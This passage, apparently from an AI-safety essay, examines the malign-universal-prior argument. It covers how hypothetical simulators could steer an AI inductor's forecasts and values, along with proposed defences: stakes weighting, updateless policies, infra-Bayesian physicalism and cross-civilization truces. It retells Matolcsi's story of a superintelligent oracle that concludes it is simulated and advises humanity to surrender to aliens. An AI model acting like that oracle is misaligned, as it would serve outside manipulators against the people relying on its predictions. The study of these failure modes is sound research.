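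UDT does not usually require the simulators to ignore what they prove. Suppose they will find a proof that no target reasons about them whenever that is true. A policy of writing unless they find the proof is worth 9r, while writing regardless is worth 10r − 1. If r is 1/2 at the start, acting on the proof is worth 4.5 and ignoring it is worth 4.

The difficulty arises when someone rewards them for what they would have done had the mathematics turned out otherwise. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, so a UDT agent pays even after seeing tails. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin with the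 10,000th digit of pi, with even counting as tails and odd as heads. The digit is 8, so the predictor asks for $100, and paying brings a reward only in a situation that is mathematically impossible.

The simulators could face the same choice. Suppose a target would do what they want only if it inferred that they would write even after proving that no such target exists. If r is 1/2 before they look for a proof, writing regardless gains them 4 on average. Writing unless they find the proof loses them 0.5 on average, because if the target exists, they lose 1 by writing and get nothing in return. But once they have the proof, they know that they will lose 1 by writing and that no universe contains anyone who would reward them for it.

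*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes a tension for an agent who always does what she would have committed herself to do. She should apparently keep caring about worlds she has shown to be impossible, but under her decision procedure, the predictor's request is no different from a request to pay because 2 + 2 = 4.

It is also unclear what the predictor is supposed to work out. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* suggests that the predictor edits the agent's program, replaces its calculation of the digit with the opposite result, and checks whether the edited agent pays. A reader replies that the answer depends on how the predictor makes the edit, so there is no objective fact about what the agent would do if the digit were different. One can still determine what she would do if told that it was different, by running her program on that message. A comment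 on the other post adds that if the agent checks the digit herself, the question has no clear answer, because she would have noticed that the digit was not what the predictor supposed.

The target's method therefore matters to the simulators. A target that followed their actual reasoning would see them discover that the target exists and then write. Simulators who act on their proofs would lose nothing in that case. They would lose only if the target inserted a false proof into their reasoning and judged them by what they did next.

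The starting point must include some mathematical knowledge. *Two types of updatelessness* suggests that an agent should know little enough to pay the predictor but enough to understand the problem. The simulators must know that short programs weigh more than long ones and that their physics is simple, or they would have no reason to think that their message matters. Yet they must not know whether a target exists. Both kinds of knowledge may come from the same mathematical investigation, and *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* concedes that there is no satisfactory account of which knowledge the starting point should include.

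One proposal is to ignore observations, as UDT does, but always act on the results of one's own calculations. Simulators who adopted it would keep the threshold of 1/9 when they might be run, and would stop writing if they proved that no target existed. They would give up the reward from targets with edited proofs, but they would never have a reason to avoid thinking.

### Caring about the inductor's universe

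All these recommendations, including CDT's, assume that the simulators care what the target does in its own universe. It is not enough that their decision procedure also operates elsewhere. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), which defends CDT, illustrates this with a lesion that causes disease and also affects which decision rule people use. It argues that FDT should still recommend smoking to someone who enjoys it, because the decisions of other people who share her decision function are irrelevant to her. The simulators' other instances matter to them only because of the 10 they hope to gain.

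Oesterheld similarly requires that distant cooperators care about one another's parts of the universe. He imagines a species that cares only about its own members, not about simulations of them. If its members can't exist in our universe, nothing we do here can benefit them. Simulators with values like these would gain nothing from a target, however reliably it predicted them.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* supposes that the simulators want resources in other universes. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* treats this as a real obstacle, because such a civilization must care a great deal about influencing the mathematical multiverse, and Wyeth suspects that caring about it may be a philosophical mistake. Even partial indifference would matter. If the simulators value what happens in the target's universe a tenth as much as they would value the same thing at home,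 the gain of 10 shrinks to 1. That is no more than they give up to send the message, even if a target certainly exists and infers their choice without error.

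## Can the target cancel the influence by how it makes decisions?

We can test how the simulators influence the target by giving it a new policy and checking what else changes. If the influence is ordinary causation, it should affect the target regardless of what the target thinks of the simulators. But if the simulators influence the target only through its reasoning about them, it should be able to prevent this by refusing to respond.

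Suppose the target in the toy case decides never to act on the screen. The screen still shows 2/7 when the simulators write 1, because the inductor's arithmetic does not depend on what anyone does with the result. The decision keeps the simulators from influencing the target's act, but they still influence its forecast. Simulators who model the target well will see that they have nothing to gain and may stop trying to influence it, but whatever ends up in the cell is still their program's output.

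The same policy is more effective against simulators who work by copying the target, since they gain nothing by copying a target that ignores its copies. If the target is known to have this policy, the target has little reason to think it is a copy, so the policy removes that belief as well as any action the target would have based on it.

Ignoring the screen, though, also discards the predictions of the other two programs. They hold 5/7 of the weight, and one of them may be right. The target would prefer a policy that keeps their contribution to the forecast.

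### An oracle that believes it is simulated

In a 2024 story, Matolcsi imagines that humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. A neighbouring alien civilization demands territory. The demands are unjust and meeting them would harm humanity, which by any ordinary calculation would win a war. Humanity asks the oracle how likely the human president is to approve of the outcome ten years later if humanity goes to war, and if it gives in.

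The oracle then considers whether it is in a simulation. Simulating only an oracle and its observations for a short time takes little compute, so there may be millions of simulated decisions like this for every real one. The oracle concludes that it is probably in such a simulation, and that someone is running it to influence oracles in real universes that reason the same way. It then works out what the simulators probably want. Human values turn out to be unusual among civilizations and the aliens' values more common, so the simulators would probably like the aliens to gain. Inside the simulation, they can show the oracle an approving president if it recommends giving in and a disapproving one if it recommends war. The oracle therefore predicts approval if humanity gives in, and humanity hands over the territory.

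Matolcsi attributes this partly to a difference between the oracle's position and everyone else's. In one example, a farmer whose planet now belongs to the aliens argues that nobody would simulate a poor farmer's life in detail just to sway an oracle, so the farmer is probably real. The oracle replies that this would be a valid point if the farmer existed outside the one sentence the oracle has just heard.

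But Matolcsi thinks humanity's question was the bigger mistake. Even if the oracle assumed that the farmer and everyone else existed along with it, it could still conclude that they were all simulated. Simulating the whole Earth is worth the compute if it influences decisions that shape the future of a universe.

### Weighing by stakes

Humanity asked for a probability, but it wanted to make a good decision where the decision mattered. In base reality, the decision settles who controls large parts of the universe, while in a simulation it affects only what the simulators have set aside for that simulation. Matolcsi therefore proposes weighing each possibility by its importance as well as its probability.

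Suppose the target is 99 per cent confident that it is in a simulation, where choosing as the simulators wish is worth 1, and 1 per cent confident that it is in base reality, where choosing the other way is worth 1,000,000. Obeying the simulators then has an expected value of 0.99, against 10,000 for the other choice. The target can therefore agree with the oracle that it is probably in a simulation and still go to war, contrary to the simulators' wishes.

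Matolcsi applies this to everyday bets. While writing the story, Matolcsi thought there was a decent chance of being in a short simulation that would soon end, perhaps with a message of thanks in the sky, but would still have turned down a $100 bet that the message would appear, because the winnings would be worthless if the simulation was about to end.

The remedy works only if the real decision matters enough more than the simulated one to offset the simulators' advantage. If it matters a million times more, the target should still obey the simulators once its credence in base reality falls below about one in a million. In the universal prior, a ratio of a million cancels an advantage of about 20 bits. Kosoy's example, in which the simulators save 100 bits, would require a ratio of about 10³⁰. If the real decision settled the future of 10²² stars and the simulated one the future of a single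 star, the simulated decision would still outweigh the real one by a factor of more than 100 million.

The simulators might also try to make the simulated choice matter more, by running very large simulations or by promising rewards in their own universe. Matolcsi grants that a choice in a big simulation could matter more than a real choice in a small universe. But simulators who can offer that much must live in a huge universe, and Matolcsi points out that a pivotal decision there would matter even more.

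Weighing by stakes also helps against the output channel. Suppose the target's choice matters 1,000 times as much if the 10-bit or 12-bit program is producing its data as if the 11-bit program is. For the decision, the programs' weights then change from 4:2:1 to 4,000:2:1,000. The screen still shows 2/7 when the simulators write 1, but the target decides as if the probability of a 1 were about 0.04 per cent, so a target with a threshold of one quarter does nothing. To calculate this, the target has to know which programs are behind the 2/7 and what is at stake under each, because the total alone doesn't show the simulators' share.

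### A target that has to learn its values

The discussion under Christiano's 2016 argument contains an objection to this remedy. One participant agreed that possibilities in which little is at stake should count for less than those in which a lot is, and added that the target doesn't even need updateless decision theory to see this. But to know what is at stake, the target must already know what it values. If it has to learn this by making predictions, the simulators may control those predictions.

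The participant considered a machine that learns its values by watching a person and inferring what the person wants. The simulators can supply a hypothesis in which the creature in front of the camera only looks human and wants what the simulators want. If this hypothesis has 99 per cent of the weight, the machine will mostly value what the simulators value, and when it weighs its options by importance, the million may count in their favour.

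Another participant answered that only the simulated machines would see false evidence. A machine in base reality that always behaves as if it were outside a simulation should learn the right values, because the people it watches are real. This is correct but incomplete, because the machine must somehow identify the hypotheses it should disregard. The participant conceded that nobody had a formal way to say which programs count as simulations.

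A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests a partial solution. To keep its weight, the simulators' hypothesis has to agree with the honest one most of the time. The machine could therefore learn what the person is trying to achieve from periods when all its main hypotheses agree, and heavily discount periods when they diverge. It would learn only instrumental goals, such as keeping the power on or staying out of debt, and not what the person ultimately wants. Someone replied that this is a decent approach for a person who needs only that and plans to use the result to build better systems.

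### Importance weights set in advance

Designers who can't trust the machine to learn what matters might specify what matters beforehand. Taylor considers an inductor that finds the inductors in the universe receiving the data it has seen, and gives more weight to those whose decisions affect more of the universe. This would favour natural Earths over the zoo Earths that aliens keep, because a natural Earth affects far more of the universe than a zoo Earth does.

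The aliens can then manipulate the weights. Suppose the designers measure importance by the volume of space that a planet's inhabitants can reach, and a natural Earth can reach a million units. The aliens keep 1,000 zoos and give each one access to 10,000 units of empty space that nobody wants. Together the zoos score 10 million, so the aliens control the prediction while giving up almost nothing they value. Counting only habitable space would stop this trick, but the designers would have to know which regions are habitable before they had an inductor to help them find out.

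Taylor compares the difficulty to trading with distant aliens before knowing which resources one values. Taylor is pessimistic about getting the weights right in advance, and reports that Christiano was too.

### Bad decisions or bad beliefs

Commenters on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* disagree about whether this is a problem with the prior. One thinks it is mainly a problem with the target's decision theory, because a target that won't give in is not worth copying.

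The commenter makes this more precise by comparing how probable two worlds are, given everything the target has observed. One is the real world, and in the other some agent has simulated all those observations to gain influence. The agent is malign with respect to the target if the simulated world is more probable. But the simulated world's probability depends on how the target would respond. If the target supposes that it would ignore the simulation, the agent has no motive to run one, and that probability falls to zero.

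The opposing commenter answers that every decision theory needs a model of the situation, and that the simulators have corrupted that model. To the target, a malign hypothesis is simply a belief about how the world is. The target can't decide to disregard its beliefs on the ground that they were planted to manipulate it, because that would be another belief. The commenter also asks what it would mean for a target to ignore part of its own world model when choosing. The other side appeals to logical counterfactuals, which functional decision theory also needs and which have not been formalized.

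In the toy case, the policy of refusing would have to work by changing what the 11-bit program outputs, because it can't change the program's initial weight. It can do this if the simulators model the target accurately and decide that reproducing its data isn't worth the effort. The program would then have failed to match the data long ago and would have no weight left. So if a target refuses and still finds 2/7 of its weight on the simulators, it has learned that they misjudged it or that they want something other than its obedience. It still has to decide what to do about that weight.

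To refuse, the target must also know whom it is refusing. If it only has a forecast that most of its options will end in disaster, it can't tell a threat from a warning. The argument about beliefs seems right for such a target, while the argument about decision theory is stronger for one that can inspect its hypotheses and recognize the simulators in them.

A target that can do this may still want to comply. In the earlier example with copies, the original lost 90 by handing over its resources and each copy received 10. If the target cares only about what happens outside simulations, a policy of complying is worth −90. If it values its copies' rewards as much as its own losses and there are ten copies, the policy is worth 10. Under updateless decision theory, the first target refuses and the second complies, only because their values differ.

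In the same discussion, another commenter suggests that causal decision theory (CDT) protects the target, because a CDT agent doesn't bargain with universes it doesn't believe it is in, and experience should correct a mistaken belief about where it is. A reply points out that the simulators can manipulate that belief, since even a CDT agent will obey them if it is confident enough that it is a copy. Experience may correct the belief too late if the agent has already done something irreversible, like the AI in Kosoy's example that replaces itself. If the simulators promise a reward, a target outside the simulation will eventually notice that it hasn't arrived. Threats can stay credible for longer, since a target that always obeys never finds out whether the simulators would have carried them out.

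### Starting from the world instead of the observations

Christiano told Kosoy that ruling out malign hypotheses basically requires a decision-theoretic approach. Otherwise the simulators benefit from knowing which predictions matter. Xu guesses that a civilization would care about only one in a million to one in a billion universes, and perhaps one in 1,000 decisions. Concentrating its predictions on those cases would multiply its weight there by 10⁹ to 10¹², a gain of about 30 to 40 bits. An ordinary inductor doesn't account for the importance of its predictions, so its honest hypotheses get no such bonus.

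Christiano imagines an agent that starts with a utility function and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. It uses induction only to learn how its decision correlates with what it values. The simulators may dominate this agent's forecasts of its own experiences without dominating its forecasts of what it considers morally valuable. Something like the universal prior still affects how the agent evaluates the world. If its designers define its utility function by having it learn from a human through its own observations, Christiano thinks it is vulnerable again, as the 2016 objection implies.

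Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, developed with Alexander Appel, attempts to build an agent that starts from the world. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy explains the problem with agents that describe everything from their own viewpoint. Suppose someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, and every pixel goes black. The AI can consider the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black. This adds very few bits, because "all black" is a simple event in its data. A physicist would dismiss the hypothesis at once, since nothing about this camera is special from the outside.

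Under infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis describes the whole world from the outside. The agent knows its own source code and searches the hypothetical world for places where that code is running. The agent should expect to observe whatever inputs the code receives there. If the code runs nowhere in that world, the agent can more or less ignore the hypothesis.

The "infra-Bayesian" part concerns worlds too complicated for the agent to model. The agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and picks the policy whose worst expected result across the set is best. Kosoy gives the example of a sequence in which the even bits follow a rule and the odd bits follow no pattern the agent has considered. An ordinary Bayesian who assumes that the odd bits are fair coin tosses may fail to learn the rule for the even bits, but an infra-Bayesian can learn it without committing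 to a probability distribution for the odd bits. Kosoy says that in problems like Newcomb's, these agents behave roughly as functional decision theory recommends.

This would remove much of the simulators' advantage, which came from saving the bits that an honest program needs to connect its physics with the target's sensors. Here no hypothesis has to include that connection. Kosoy accepts that malign hypotheses would remain, but argues that they would lose their astronomical lead because they would have to explain something about the laws of physics that the true hypothesis leaves unexplained.

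Kosoy also suspects, but has not proved, that two such agents in the same universe would reach the same beliefs. If so, Matolcsi's oracle and farmer could no longer disagree about whether the farmer exists. That alone would not cancel the simulators' influence, because an oracle that agrees with everyone that they are being simulated can still give advice that suits the simulators.

Christiano agrees that the change removes one of the simulators' advantages but doubts that it solves the problem. Kosoy hopes to combine it with confidence thresholds, under which an AI takes an action only if it is acceptable under every reasonably likely hypothesis. Christiano points out that this fails if the malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999 per cent of the probability, so the honest hypothesis has to be within about 30 bits of them. Kosoy thinks removing the bridge between physics and observation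 is enough to achieve this, but Christiano does not. They are closer on decisions. Christiano says any approach that judges policies by their consequences seems fine, and Kosoy replies that infra-Bayesian physicalism does this, with an updateless rule that doesn't use the agent's expectations about its own experiences.

### Giving the simulators no reason to try

A target can also make itself unattractive to simulators. Xu suggests choosing the universal machine U according to very precise historical data. The simulators would then have to reproduce that history in detail to learn which version of the prior the target uses, and no civilization could rely on having an especially short description under that version. Xu notes that this might not deter simulators with enough computing power. It also might not deter civilizations that coordinate with one another, because they don't need to know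 which of them the chosen version favours.

A more general argument is that civilizations have reason to leave one another alone. Xu observes that how humanity reasons is evidence of how others reason. If we conclude that the prior is malign and refuse to use it for decisions, others probably will too, and then nobody has reason to spend resources on influencing it.

In the 2024 discussion, nostalgebraist reached a more optimistic version of this conclusion. If everyone is in some computable universe and trying to work out which one, the would-be manipulators are in the same position as their victims. A civilization that decides to manipulate is in effect deciding that others who reason as it does will manipulate it. Manipulation also uses resources, so these civilizations would all do better to abstain, and could then all safely trust the prior.

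Suppose, for illustration, that relying on the prior is worth 5 to each civilization, manipulating others brings a net gain of 4, and being manipulated brings a loss of 10. If all civilizations manipulate, each ends up with −1. If all stop using the prior, as in Xu's version, each gets 0. If all use it and none manipulates, each gets 5.

This has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma between deterministic twins. If a civilization treats the others' choices as fixed, it calculates that manipulating gains it 4, whatever they do. Causal decision theory therefore recommends manipulating if the civilization is confident enough that an inductor is running it. Evidential and functional decision theory compare 5 with −1 and recommend abstaining, if the civilizations' choices really are linked. The truce therefore depends on the kind of link between separate universes that the causal view leaves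 out.

It also depends on the civilizations being alike. Xu gives the example of a universe with so much computing power that its inhabitants start making decisions with a close approximation to the prior as soon as someone discovers it, before anyone has worked out the danger. Other civilizations may see the danger but be unable to coordinate. A participant who replied to nostalgebraist imagined whole regions of powerful but naive agents that had not evolved to resist this sort of pressure.

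When some targets are naive, the civilizations that understand the problem can choose a more selective policy and manipulate only those that don't. If they all do this, they still leave one another alone, so each keeps the 5 and can add the gains from its victims. The argument for abstaining gives them no reason to spare a target that would never have reasoned as they do.

Nostalgebraist recognized another exception, which is that simulators in a computable universe would not have to fear being in the position of a target that uses the exact universal prior. However, nostalgebraist's objection about computability makes it doubtful that these simulators could predict what such a target would do.

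Differences in simplicity weaken the truce even among civilizations that all understand it. If one universe's description is 30 bits shorter than another's, its program has about a billion times the weight on the same machine. Its inhabitants can greatly change the other civilization's forecasts, while the other civilization can hardly affect theirs. Xu thinks that for any version of the prior, a single simple universe may have most of the influence. The civilization in that universe would lose very little if all the others copied its decision to manipulate.
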